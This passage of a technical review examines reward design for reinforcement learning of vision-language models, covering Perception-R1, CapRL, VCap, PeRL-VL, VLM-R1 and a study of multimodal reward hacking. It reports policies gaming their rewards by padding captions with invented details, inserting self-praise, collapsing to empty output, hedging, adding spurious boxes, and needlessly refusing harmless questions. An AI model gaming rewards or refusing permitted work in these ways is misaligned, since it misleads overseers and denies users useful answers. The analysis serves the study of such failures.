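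Xiao and colleagues attribute the small effect of $\gamma$ to this normalisation. For values from 0.1 to 0.9, the average score over eight benchmarks stayed between 52.5 and 53.0, against 50.6 with answer-only GRPO. The normalisation also means that a small $\gamma$ gives little protection against a bad judge. As the policy learns to solve the training problems, more groups will contain only correct answers, and the judge alone will determine how those groups change the policy. Training makes 25 passes over the data with no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to its starting point.

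### Why counting facts invites padding

False statements outside the list of annotations do not lower the reward, as the earlier example with four annotations showed. In the parallelogram example, the response could have given angle J as 65° instead of 56° and earned the same reward. The judge's prompt includes the instruction to "focus only on whether the information is present, not on its correctness or relevance".

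Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, separate two qualities of a caption that help to explain the problem. If $B_x$ is the set of facts in the image and $B_y$ the set of facts that the caption asserts, then

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{|B_x\cap B_y|}{|B_x|}\qquad \text{correctness}=\frac{|B_x\cap B_y|}{|B_y|}$$

Perception-R1's reward estimates completeness, using the annotations in place of $B_x$. A false statement makes $B_y$ larger, which lowers correctness but does not affect completeness.

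As long as the judge works properly, adding a statement can therefore raise the perception reward but never lower it. Suppose that a guess has probability $q$ of matching an annotation that the response has not yet covered, and is otherwise false. With $m$ annotations, the expected gain is $q\gamma/m$, which is positive however unlikely the guess is to be right. For four annotations and $\gamma=0.7$, a guess that is right one time in ten gains 0.0175 on average. If the reward also subtracted $c$ for each false statement, guessing would pay only when

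$$q>\frac{c}{c+\gamma/m}$$

If the penalty for a false statement equaled the reward for a match, the policy would have to be right more than half the time to gain from adding statements. Perception-R1 has no such penalty. Its answer reward discourages padding only when the padding leads to a wrong answer.

This kind of padding does seem to occur in caption training. Tang and colleagues describe training with only a completeness reward, in which a fixed judge model tries to answer stored questions about the image using the caption. Late in training, correctness dropped markedly while the reward kept rising. They conclude that the captions were accumulating invented details that no question covered. They also used a model to estimate correctness, by checking the caption's claims against the image, rather than having people count false statements. *VCap* (2026) likewise notes that hallucinations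 outside the question pool carry no penalty, so the policy can drift in ways the reward cannot detect.

However, rewarding coverage doesn't always make descriptions less accurate. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) break each video caption into separate claims and use a VLM to check each claim against the video. Recall is the share of a reference caption's claims that the new caption recovers, and precision is the share of the new caption's claims that the video supports. They trained the same model with different rewards and tested it on DREAM-1K, a separate benchmark.

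| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 31.4 | 38.8 | 34.7 |
| Recall only | 36.4 | 39.9 | 38.1 |
| Precision only | 43.1 | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Both | 48.2 | 36.3 | 41.4 |

The recall reward raised precision by five points, and including precision in the reward raised it much further. The five-point gain may have come from the video check, which a claim had to pass before it earned any credit. Perception-R1 has no equivalent check. Gao, Dong and colleagues also had to limit the recall credit for true claims that were missing from the reference, because without the limit the model exploited the reward by writing correct but redundant details.

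Limiting length is a cruder remedy. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) notes that longer captions can raise a coverage reward, and sets a length budget for each image. It also penalises statements that contradict a checklist item, but this only catches contradictions on subjects the checklist covers. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) avoids scoring free descriptions, arguing that such scores are very sensitive to phrasing and redundancy. It instead uses a checklist of sub-questions about the image, which leaves less room for padding because each question is about something specific.

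### Repetition, and what the reward adds

When Xiao and colleagues added the perception reward in Perception-R1, they saw more repetition, and the policy's reasoning got worse. Repeating a fact shouldn't earn anything, because each annotation counts only once, but the parallelogram example suggests a possible reason. If the judge misses a fact in one wording and accepts it in another, stating it several ways makes it more likely to be credited. Their remedy, $r_p$, penalises repeated sequences of words but not a false statement that appears once.

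The ablations make it possible to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the perception reward. These are average scores over the eight benchmarks:

| | Without repetition penalty | With repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Without perception reward | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| With perception reward | 51.6 | 53.0 |

Perception-R1 scores 2.4 points higher than plain GRPO, and the penalty alone accounts for 1.1 of those points. The perception reward adds 1.4 points with the penalty and 1.0 without it. These are modest differences between single scores, and Xiao and colleagues overstate them slightly when they write that removing either part hurts every benchmark, since both reduced versions did marginally better than the full one on EMMA, a benchmark that covers several sciences. The gain does not depend on geometry problems. Perception-R1 also beat plain GRPO by 2.1 points when trained on 16,800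 problems that mostly concerned icons and charts.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

Xiao and colleagues tested how much inaccuracy the method tolerates by flipping a fixed proportion of the judge's verdicts at random. The average score fell from 53.0 to 51.9 with 10% flipped and to 51.5 with 20%, still above plain GRPO. However, on MathVista and MathVerse, which contain many problems similar to the training data, flipping even 10% lowered the scores to slightly below those of plain GRPO.

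Training can survive random flips because they don't favour any kind of response. If a verdict $o$ flips with probability $p$, its expected value becomes

$$p+(1-2p)\,o$$

At $p=0.2$, the expected reward is 0.2 for a missing fact and 0.8 for a fact that is present, so on average the reward still ranks responses correctly. The flips add noise, but rewording a response does not make them more likely.

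A weak judge's mistakes can depend on the wording of a response, so the policy can learn to exploit them. In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with smaller models from the same family and kept $\gamma$ at 0.7. Weaker judges produced worse policies. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored lower on two benchmarks than it had before training.

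| Benchmark | Untrained | Plain GRPO | 7B judge | 32B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 47.4 | 51.3 | 46.1 | 54.3 |
| MathVision | 25.1 | 26.6 | 24.2 | 28.6 |

The answer reward kept its usual weight, so the judge's verdicts more than cancelled the improvement that the answer reward normally brings. With weak judges, the perception reward also rose quickly and saturated early, which Xiao and colleagues reasonably interpret as severe reward hacking. A judge that accepted everything would give every response the same perception reward, and training would then look much like plain GRPO. A result below the untrained model suggests that the judge gave higher rewards to worse responses. But the reward curves and benchmark scores don't show what the policy wrote to earn those rewards.

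A stronger judge takes a lot of computation. Judging takes 47.5 of the 154.3 seconds in an average training step, which makes a step 44.5% longer than in plain GRPO, and eight of the 16 processors run only the judge. These figures give some support to the complaint about latency in the later Vision-SR1 abstract.

### A VLM as the direct scorer

Xiao and colleagues also tried computing the reward without annotations. They gave the image and the response to Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger VLM from the same family as the policy, and asked it to score, from 0 to 1, how well the two agree.

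| Benchmark | Plain GRPO | VLM as scorer | Perception-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 73.3 | 73.2 | 74.2 |
| MathVerse | 51.3 | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| MathVision | 26.6 | 26.8 | 28.6 |
| WeMath | 69.5 | 66.3 | 72.0 |
| MMMU | 58.0 | 58.9 | 60.8 |
| MMMU-Pro | 38.2 | 40.6 | 42.4 |
| MMStar | 63.1 | 61.7 | 64.5 |
| EMMA | 24.9 | 26.6 | 27.5 |
| Average | 50.6 | 51.0 | 53.0 |

The VLM scorer did worse than the annotations on all eight benchmarks, most clearly on WeMath. It still beat plain GRPO on five of them, so the run did not collapse as the one with the 7B judge did.

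Xiao and colleagues attribute the result to reward hacking. In their training curves, the VLM's score rises rapidly and levels off around step 100 of about 280. From then on, the answer reward stays below that of Perception-R1. This fits hacking, but the policy may simply lack the useful signal that Perception-R1 continues to receive, because the scores no longer distinguish between responses once nearly all of them are high. Deciding between these explanations would require an independent check of how accurate the policy's descriptions were by step 100.

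The comparison also changes two things at once. The VLM scorer reads the image itself and gives one overall grade, whereas the annotation judge gives a verdict for each fact. Either difference could make the VLM scorer easier to mislead. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of a problem with how VLM judges use images. When the image conflicts with the text, they tend to reward a plausible account over a correct one. This bias appeared in controlled tests with altered images, so it doesn't depend on a policy that has changed during training.

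### Distribution shift or a judge that was weak from the start

All the scorers in these experiments had fixed weights, and the annotations never changed. The judge-size experiment shows that a weak judge can ruin a training run, but it did not test whether updating that judge during training would have helped.

A small judge probably makes many matching errors from the first training step. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) tested how well a language model can verify an answer by deciding whether two answers mean the same thing. With a plain prompt, the model was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 91.9% for a more structured procedure. If a 7B judge matches annotations about as accurately as the plainly prompted model, roughly a fifth of its judgments would be wrong before the policy had changed. The early saturation also suggests early errors, since a policy that soon reaches a high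 score may not have needed to move far from its usual responses. Sun and colleagues also blamed a reward model that was weak from the start.

This doesn't rule out shift, because the policy may have moved quickly towards wording that the 7B judge handles even worse than it handled the early responses. Part of the effect is easy to measure. At step zero, every judge scores responses from the same untrained policy, so any difference between the 7B and 32B judges can't be due to changes in the policy. Measuring the rest would require the comparison of early and late responses described earlier.

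The results with the 32B judge are evidence against the strongest version of the claim in Vision-SR1's first abstract. Perception seems to have improved even though this judge also could not adapt and the policy trained against it for 25 passes with no KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues compared the trained policy with the original model on the same 50 MathVista problems they had used for answer-only training. The trained policy read 30 problems correctly, compared with 22 for the original model and 24 after answer-only training. Relative to the original model, perception changed from wrong to right on ten problems and from right to wrong on two (p = 0.04). On the part of MathVerse that puts the whole problem in the image, Perception-R1 scored 50.1 and plain GRPO 47.1.

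However, the human annotators counted a false description as a perception error only if it was essential to reaching the correct answer. A response padded with irrelevant invented details could therefore pass both the judge and the annotators.

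## Rewards from models that score image descriptions

Perception-R1 can list what matters in a diagram because a geometry problem needs only a few facts. A street photograph or a page of charts contains far more than a short list can hold, and it can be described well in many ways. Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words a description shares with a reference text, so a correct description that uses other words scores lower. Developers can avoid needing a reference by having a VLM grade the description against the image. The grade then depends on the features the VLM associates with quality, and length is one of the easiest of these to imitate.

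### Why a policy can learn length before accuracy

Suppose a judge gives a description the score $s=q+b\ell$, where $q$ is its accuracy, $\ell$ its length and $b$ the strength of the judge's preference for long text (negative if it favours short text). If accuracy and length vary independently within a GRPO group, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_\ell$, the correlation between a description's advantage and its length is

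$$\frac{b\,\sigma_\ell}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+b^2\sigma_\ell^2}}$$

All the descriptions in a group come from the same policy and the same image, so they probably share many of the same misreadings, while their lengths can differ a lot. If differences in length move the score twice as much as differences in accuracy, the advantage correlates at 0.89 with length and only 0.45 with accuracy. Length is also easier to change. The policy can add a closing paragraph for any image, but it may take a long time to learn to read small labels correctly, if it can learn to at all.

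### Two judges with opposite preferences

In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained the same small captioning model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with different rewards. One reward came from UnifiedReward-2.0-qwen-3b, a trained reward model, and another from Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself, acting as a judge. Both scoring models received the image, the caption and a prompt to grade the caption from 1 to 5 for coverage, detail and accuracy.

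With UnifiedReward, captions became shorter on average throughout training, until the policy wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's training data, which included many short captions from text-to-image datasets. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge, captions grew long and filled with material unrelated to the image, including praise for the caption itself. One caption of an opinion-poll chart stated that younger groups had "lower" percentages (76% and 82%) than older groups (51% and 68%). It ended with the claim that it was an excellent example of how to describe an image.

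The captions were compared using Prism, a test in which a text-only model answers benchmark questions from the caption alone. The table gives results for four of the eleven benchmarks and the average over all eleven.

| Captioning model | ChartQA | InfoVQA | MMStar | MathVision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B before this training | 65.6 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 22.6 | 39.9 |
| Trained with UnifiedReward | 54.9 | 33.6 | 45.4 | 24.5 | 38.4 |
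| Trained with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 71.4 | 49.3 | 47.7 | 24.1 | 42.5 |
| Trained with CapRL | 80.5 | 64.8 | 55.0 | 23.4 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model | 80.2 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 24.5 | 48.3 |

UnifiedReward made the captions less useful on average. The score of 54.9 on ChartQA must come from a version of the model before the final collapse, since the collapsed model's output, ":description", can't help answer a question about a chart. The judge that favoured long text improved the average by 2.6 points despite the padding.

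The collapse fits both explanations of reward hacking. UnifiedReward already favored short captions before training, and GRPO optimized for that bias. But giving an empty caption a high score is a worse fault than mildly favoring shorter ordinary captions, and ":description" is probably unlike anything the reward model's developers meant it to grade. The training curves are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

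Xing and colleagues conclude that such judges are "fundamentally unreliable", but two scorers with 3 billion parameters are not enough evidence for that. CapRL's reward relies on questions written by the 72-billion-parameter model, so it had better supervision as well as a different design. The test also favours CapRL, because Prism's reader here is a fine-tuned version of the model that CapRL uses during training. A newer judge did better in a later experiment. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) trained a video captioner, Qwen3-VL-4B, with a Qwen3-VL judge. The captioner's Prism average rose from 41.2 to 44.7, and it improved on all six video benchmarks. The paper's own method reached an average of 47.5.

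### Answering questions from the caption alone

CapRL scores a caption by how well a text-only model can answer questions about the image from the caption alone, rather than by having a model grade the caption directly.

1. Qwen2.5-VL-72B writes five multiple-choice questions about each image.
2. Qwen2.5-VL-3B tries each question four times with the image and four times without it. Only questions that it usually gets right with the image and usually gets wrong without it remain, which leaves about 75,000 images.
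3. The policy receives an image and an instruction to describe it, and writes a group of captions. It doesn't see the questions.
4. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reads each caption and answers questions sampled from those for that image, with the options in random order.

If the reader $M_L$ answers $N$ sampled questions $q_k$ about caption $c$, and $a_k$ is the correct answer to $q_k$, the reward is its accuracy:

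$$R(c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[M_L(c,q_k)=a_k\big]$$

In an invented example, a photograph shows two cyclists at a red light beside a blue bus with the number 42. The questions are how many cyclists there are, what colour the light is and what number the bus has. For simplicity, the reader answers each question once and gets no credit by guessing.

| Caption | Correct answers | Reward | Advantage |
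|---|---|---|---|
| Two cyclists wait at a red light beside bus 42 | 3 | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| Two cyclists wait at a red light beside a bus | 2 | 0.67 | −0.30 |
| Two cyclists wait at a green light beside bus 24 | 1 | 0.33 | −1.51 |
| The first caption, plus a sleeping dog that isn't there | 3 | 1.00 | +0.90 |

The reward penalises an omission or a misreading if a question depends on it. Style does not affect it. Self-praise in a caption may raise a judge's score, but it doesn't help the reader find the number of the bus. However, the reward does not penalise a caption for inventing a dog that no question asks about.

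Because the policy isn't given the questions, it has to describe anything a question might cover. This may explain why one question per image works almost as well as three. With 20,000 images, one question per image raised the average over five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and three raised it only to 48.5.

The captions are also useful outside Prism. Xing and colleagues pretrained other VLMs on them and compared the results with pretraining on existing captions of the same images. The average score on twelve benchmarks rose from 56.7 with the existing captions to 58.7 with the new ones for images from ShareGPT4V, and from 57.1 to 59.9 for images from DenseFusion. These results are better evidence than the Prism scores because they do not involve the text-only reader. Xing and colleagues did not run the same test on captions from the policies trained with judges.

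### What a policy can still exploit

The reward covers only what the questions cover. *VCap* points out that a question generator tends to produce easy questions about obvious things and to neglect rare details and relations between objects. CapRL narrows the range further by removing questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B can't answer when given the image. The policy starts from that same model, so CapRL mostly teaches it to write down details it could already identify if asked. This is valuable in a captioner, but it differs from learning to read details that the policy used to misread.

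The questions can also be faulty. If the reader can guess the answer from a question's wording, a bad caption earns as much reward as a good one. Xing and colleagues trained a policy on 20,000 examples that their filter had rejected, and it averaged 1.1 points lower than one trained on accepted questions. They note that the filter is strict, so many rejected questions had little wrong with them. Questions that gave their answers away more clearly might lower the average further.

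A policy might also write text that suits the reader. Shuffling the options prevents it from gaining by steering the reader towards a particular letter, and asking repeatedly averages out the reader's own bias towards certain positions. With one answer per caption the five-benchmark average was 47.3, against 48.4 with four. Hedging is harder to prevent. Suppose the policy thinks a label says 10 with 60% probability and 12 otherwise. If it writes "10", it expects to earn 0.6 on a question about the label. If it writes "10 or 12", the reader will choose correctly when the wrong value isn't among the options, and can do no better than guess between the two when it is. If the wrong value is missing with probability $u$, hedging earns

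$$u+\tfrac12(1-u)=\tfrac12(1+u)$$

which is more than 0.6 whenever $u$ exceeds 0.2. This assumes that the reader treats a hedge as evidence. The prompt tells it to rely strictly on the caption and offers an option for questions that the caption can't answer, so a cautious reader might choose that instead.

Length remains a problem even though no judge favours long captions. Each added detail might answer a hidden question, so writing more can raise the policy's reward. When Yang and colleagues trained without constraining length, captions grew until more than 30% of responses were cut off at the maximum length.

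### What CapRL++ changes

CapRL++ extends the method to video and adds a reward for staying within a length budget. A caption earns the full length reward up to 2,048 tokens, then the reward declines linearly to zero at 3,072. The length reward kept caption length stable and made generation about 9% faster, with similar results on several video benchmarks.

The budget does little to prevent padding below 2,048 tokens. If every caption in a group is under that limit, they all receive the same length reward, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. A caption can therefore contain well over a thousand words, accurate or not, without lowering its length reward.

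The questions now come from two generators, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B and Gemini-3-Flash, so that the blind spots of either one matter less. For videos, some questions are about when an event happens. Only these questions test whether the timestamps in a caption are right, because a separate format reward checks only that the timestamps are well formed and in order, and a policy could earn that reward with invented times.

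Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy and coverage separately, before and after training, in Qwen2.5-VL-3B for images and Qwen3-VL-4B for video.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT (images) | 79.3 | 80.5 | 59.3 | 73.7 |
| DREAM-1K (video) | 89.4 | 82.3 | 33.4 | 45.4 |
| CaReBench, actions (video) | 81.5 | 70.5 | 23.9 | 40.6 |
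| CaReBench, objects (video) | 80.3 | 70.6 | 29.9 | 54.8 |

For images, nearly all the improvement was in coverage, and accuracy did not fall. For videos, accuracy fell by 7 to 11 points, as one would expect from a reward that doesn't penalise invented details that no question asks about. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to longer captions, which offer more chances for error, and partly to correct details that count as errors because the reference caption lacks them. The second reason probably explains only part of the drop, at least on DREAM-1K, where they had already made the references more detailed and relaxed the matching for plausible details.

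Tang and colleagues' experiment with a completeness reward, described earlier, showed a similar drop in correctness for images. The HAT result shows that correctness doesn't always drop. *VCap* reports a much lower factuality score for CapRL, 63.8, the lowest of the models it compares. But the comparison doesn't include the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so we can't tell whether training lowered the score.

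### A weak reference caption in VCap

VCap goes back to using a reference caption, but doesn't require the policy to imitate it. A frozen VLM receives the image, the reference and the policy's caption. It looks for facts in the reference that the policy's caption omits and for contradictions between the two, then checks each one against the image. If the image contradicts the reference, the VLM treats the image as correct.

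The VLM gives separate marks from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality, and the reward is

$$r=0.05\,s_{\text{corr}}+0.04\,s_{\text{comp}}+0.01\,s_{\text{txt}}$$

The text quality score covers fluency and repetition. It also penalises claims such as "all elements have been described", the kind of self-praise that CapRL's judge had rewarded.

A simple model explains why the reference can be weak. Suppose an image contains $N$ facts and the reference mentions $m$ of them, chosen at random. The new caption states $c$ facts correctly and gets $e$ others wrong. The probability that it covers the whole reference, and the probability that none of its errors concerns a fact in the reference, are

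$$P_{\text{comp}}=\binom{c}{m}\Big/\binom{N}{m}\qquad P_{\text{corr}}=\binom{N-e}{m}\Big/\binom{N}{m}$$

where $\binom{N}{m}$ is the number of ways to choose $m$ facts from $N$. For an image with 20 facts, this gives:

| New caption | Test | Reference with 5 facts | Reference with 10 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 facts correct | Covers the reference | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 18 facts correct | Covers the reference | 0.55 | 0.24 |
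| 1 error | Escapes detection | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 errors | Escapes detection | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The shorter reference reveals fewer faults, but with either one the policy does best by stating every fact and making no errors. If the policy had to imitate the reference instead, it would do best by stopping at 5 or 10 facts.

The assumption of randomness is the weak point, because a VLM writing a reference will also mention the obvious things first. *VCap*'s criticism of question generators therefore applies to its own references too. In the first round of training, the references came from the untrained policy, Qwen3-VL-8B, which probably overlooks much of what the trained one overlooks. If a description includes a dog that isn't in the image, a reference that doesn't mention animals won't contradict it. The VLM is instructed to look for objects that aren't in the image, but whether it finds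 them depends on how well it can recognize what is there.

*VCap* tests each part of the reward by removing it. The scores are from CapMAS, an image-captioning benchmark whose average also includes an overall rating.

| Reward in the first round | Factuality | Coverage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 76.25 | 71.30 | 77.91 |
| Full reward | 81.48 | 73.95 | 81.52 |
| No reference caption | 76.27 | 70.24 | 77.65 |
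| No image | 81.37 | 73.77 | 81.04 |
| No correctness mark | 76.03 | 73.34 | 78.84 |
| No completeness mark | 80.98 | 72.94 | 80.83 |

Without the reference, the scorer is an ordinary VLM judge, and training produced no gain on this benchmark. On another benchmark, DecapBench, precision rose from 82.7 to 85.8 and recall fell from 55.6 to 53.2, which suggests that the policy became more cautious and said less. The instructions for that run also penalised courtesy phrases and notes about modifications. This comparison is fairer than CapRL's because the two runs differ mainly in whether the judge has a reference.

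Removing the correctness mark eliminated the gain in factuality, so rewarding coverage alone would not have made the captions more accurate. But removing the image lowered the score by only half a point, which is odd because the design uses the image to resolve every disagreement. Most of the gain seems to have come from comparing the two texts.

A second round replaced the original references with captions from the trained policy and restarted training from the untrained model. Factuality rose to 86.42. Precision on DecapBench fell slightly, from 87.80 to 86.42, although *VCap* reports improvement on every metric.

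The resulting captions average 1,511 words, compared with 351 to 497 for four larger commercial and open models. In a study of 500 images, human annotators confirmed 4,137 omissions in VCap's captions and 4,289 in those of the closest competitor, Seed 2.0 Pro, whose captions are a third as long. They also confirmed 494 false statements for VCap and 442 for Seed. The test favoured long captions because each model's captions were checked against those of the others, so only VCap avoided comparison with VCap's very long captions. Even so, VCap had only slightly fewer omissions than Seed with three times as many words, which suggests that the reward still favours length. The reward matched the human ranking on 61.1% of pairs, with ties counted as agreement, so it is a noisy measure of human preference.

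### PeRL-VL keeps the judge

*More Than the Final Answer* (Just, Fan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a VLM as judge but gives it a narrower task. Its method, PeRL-VL, has the policy write a description, then its reasoning, then an answer. GPT-4o receives the image, the question and the description. It returns 1 if the description is both faithful to the image and sufficient to solve the problem, and 0 otherwise.

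These two conditions discourage both drifts seen in CapRL's judge runs. An empty description is insufficient, and a padded one risks failing because of a single false detail. If each extra detail has a 10% chance of being false, and the judge detects half of the false ones, adding ten details lowers the chance of passing to $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The question also limits what the description needs to contain, although a policy given the question could satisfy the sufficiency condition by putting the answer in the description.

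Just and colleagues tried adding the description reward to the answer reward, and also making one depend on the other:

$$r=0.1\,r_{\text{fmt}}+0.9\,r_{\text{ans}}\big[\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,r_{\text{desc}}\big]$$

The description doesn't affect the reward when $\gamma=1$, but when $\gamma=0$ a correct answer earns only the format reward unless GPT-4o approves the description. The full method starts with supervised training on 20,000 text-only mathematics and coding problems.

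| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HallusionBench | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.80 | 62.57 |
| Text-only reasoning | 41.40 | 64.14 |
| Answer reward only (γ = 1) | 37.67 | 64.31 |
| Answer and description rewards added | 47.33 | 66.62 |
| Answer reward requires approval (γ = 0) | 47.22 | 67.18 |
| Full PeRL-VL | 55.90 | 68.75 |

The abstract gives the improvement as 63.3% to 68.8%, but the base model's five scores average 62.6%. The full method improves on that average by 6.2 points. Answer-only training adds 1.7 points, the description reward 2.9 and the text-only stage 1.6, when added in that order. Two thirds of the description reward's contribution comes from HallusionBench, a test of false visual claims on which answer-only training had lowered the model's score.

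The contribution of 2.9 points may come partly from format, because the answer-only policy didn't have to write a description. Another run used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the policy's starting model, as judge instead of GPT-4o, and averaged 65.2. The policy wrote descriptions in both runs, so the two-point drop from the GPT-4o run must come from the change of judge, apart from random variation. The remaining 0.9 points over answer-only training could come from the weaker judge's rewards or simply from writing a description first.

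Just and colleagues tested for hacking, but mainly of the answer reward. They asked GPT-4o to check the reasoning in responses produced during training. Among responses with a correct answer, GPT-4o judged the reasoning faulty in 41.4% after answer-only training and in 33.2% when the answer reward required an approved description. However, GPT-4o had also supplied the description reward, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors could also do better on this check. HallusionBench is a more independent test because GPT-4o did not score it, and the large gain there makes it unlikely that the policy had learned only to get higher scores from GPT-4o.

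## Experiments that compare the reward with an independent measure of success

In the PeRL-VL experiments, GPT-4o checked the reasoning but had also supplied the description reward. A more independent measure can come from stored correct answers, a model that took no part in training or, in robotics, a simulator that records what happened. Such measures can also help show whether a scorer's errors developed during training or were there from the start.

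### Extra boxes in object detection

Reward hacking doesn't require a learned scorer. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to find objects in images. The model receives a list of object names and returns labelled boxes. A program scores the answer by comparing these boxes with stored correct ones and computing mean average precision (mAP), a standard metric for object detectors.

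Average precision is calculated by going down a ranked list of predicted boxes and recording the share that are correct so far each time a new object is found. Once the policy has found every object, wrong boxes further down the list therefore don't lower the score. If an image contains two cats, two correct boxes score 1, and adding eight wrong boxes after them leaves the score at 1.

Shen and colleagues report reward hacking in this task. To discourage redundant boxes, they multiplied the score by

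$$s=\min\!\left(1,\frac{L_{\text{gt}}}{L_{\text{pred}}}\right)$$

where $L_{\text{gt}}$ is the number of correct boxes and $L_{\text{pred}}$ the number of predicted ones. Ten boxes for two cats now earn only 0.2. They found that this factor improved detection, although it still leaves some guesses free. If the policy has found two of four cats, it can add two wild guesses and $s$ stays at 1.

The scoring formula had a loophole before training began. Like Perception-R1's checklist, it rewarded the policy for what it found but did not necessarily penalize it for making things up.

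### Three rewards for deciding when to refuse

Yao, Wang and colleagues made a larger set of comparisons in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on questions about images. The models should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The researchers first trained each model on example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then used GRPO to train it on one of three rewards.

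| Reward | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Whether the response contains a refusal phrase, given a label for the question's risk |
| Answer-aware | The same, plus the share of a reference answer's words that appear in the response |
| Evidence-aware | The same as answer-aware, plus words from a stored list of things in the image, with a penalty for words found in neither the list nor the reference |

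A large Qwen model wrote the labels, references and lists before training. During training on these questions, all three rewards are fixed rules that match and count words, so most of the study concerns imperfect rules rather than an external model's judgement.

The outcome-only reward gives 3 points for refusing a risky question and −3 for answering it. For a harmless question, it gives 1.5 for answering and −1.5 for refusing. If the policy can't tell the two kinds apart and a question is risky with probability $p$, the average reward is $4.5p-1.5$ for refusing and $1.5-4.5p$ for answering. Refusing therefore has the higher average reward whenever $p$ is above one third. Yao and colleagues deliberately built in this bias towards refusal.

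The reward has another, less discussed flaw. It treats any response without a refusal phrase as an answer, subtracts 0.01 points per word, and adds a small bonus for exceeding five words. As a result, a six-word reply with no useful content scores 1.54 on a harmless question, while a helpful 100-word reply scores 0.60. The answer-aware reward mostly removes this problem by adding up to 3 points for covering the reference.

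### Four measures of hacking

Yao and colleagues compared these rewards with judgments from Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model that they call the oracle. It received the image, the question, the risk label, the reference answer and the response. They used one prompt to have it classify whether the response was hacking, which covers needless refusals, stock phrases and generic or irrelevant answers. They used another to have it score the responses before and after reinforcement learning from 0 to 10.

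Suppose that a test has five questions, with these invented results:

| Question | Reward before | Reward after | Oracle's label after | Oracle's score before | Oracle's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.4 | Hacking | 8 | 3 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.2 | Hacking | 4 | 3 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.3 | Not hacking | 6 | 8 |
| D | 1.3 | 1.2 | Not hacking | 7 | 7 |
| E | 1.2 | 1.1 | Not hacking | 8 | 7 |

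The four measures are then:

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking rate (RHR) | Share of trained responses that the oracle labels as hacking | 2 of 5, or 40% |
| Newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) | The same share among responses whose reward rose | 2 of 3, or 67% |
| Reward–oracle gap (ROG) | Mean change in the oracle's score | −1.0 |
| Worse rate (WR) | Share of responses whose oracle score fell | 3 of 5, or 60% |

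Yao and colleagues found that NRFR exceeded RHR for the 2B and 32B models with both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward. They conclude that reinforcement learning actively creates failures. But NRFR doesn't measure whether a failure is new. In the example, the policy may have answered question B just as evasively before training, and the response would still count towards NRFR because its reward rose. A higher NRFR shows that the reward's gains fall disproportionately on bad responses. Showing that these failures are new would also require the oracle's label for each response before training.

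ROG and WR are better evidence of harm because they compare the two versions directly. With the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's reward rose during training while its ROG fell to −0.98.

### Larger models and better rewards

These are the hacking rates on 320 clearly harmless or clearly risky test questions, together with the changes in quality for the answer-aware reward:

| Model | RHR, outcome-only | RHR, answer-aware | RHR, evidence-aware | ROG, answer-aware | WR, answer-aware |
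|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

Both a larger model and a better reward reduced hacking. With the outcome-only reward, however, most of the improvement from increasing model size had occurred by 8 billion parameters. Above that size, the hacking rate fell only from 19.1% to 18.3%, a difference of about three questions. The 32B model still gave worse responses than its SFT version to 54.9% of the questions, with an ROG of −0.64.

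The answer-aware reward raised average quality at every model size, though the 8B model's gain of a hundredth of a point is negligible. Even at 32B, more than a quarter of the responses got worse.

Adding questions of uncertain risk to the training and test sets raised the 2B model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward. This is unsurprising because that reward gives 2 points for refusing such a question and 0.5 for answering it, while the reference response answers it with a safety note. The answer-aware reward gives more points for answering, but its hacking rate still rose from 25.5% to 30.6%. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to reward design, but part of it may be due to harder questions.

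The oracle belongs to the same model family as the policies, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not back it with large-scale human labelling. But its task here is easier than judging a description, because the risk label and reference answer in its prompt let it recognise a needless refusal without reading the image closely.

### One loophole and three algorithms

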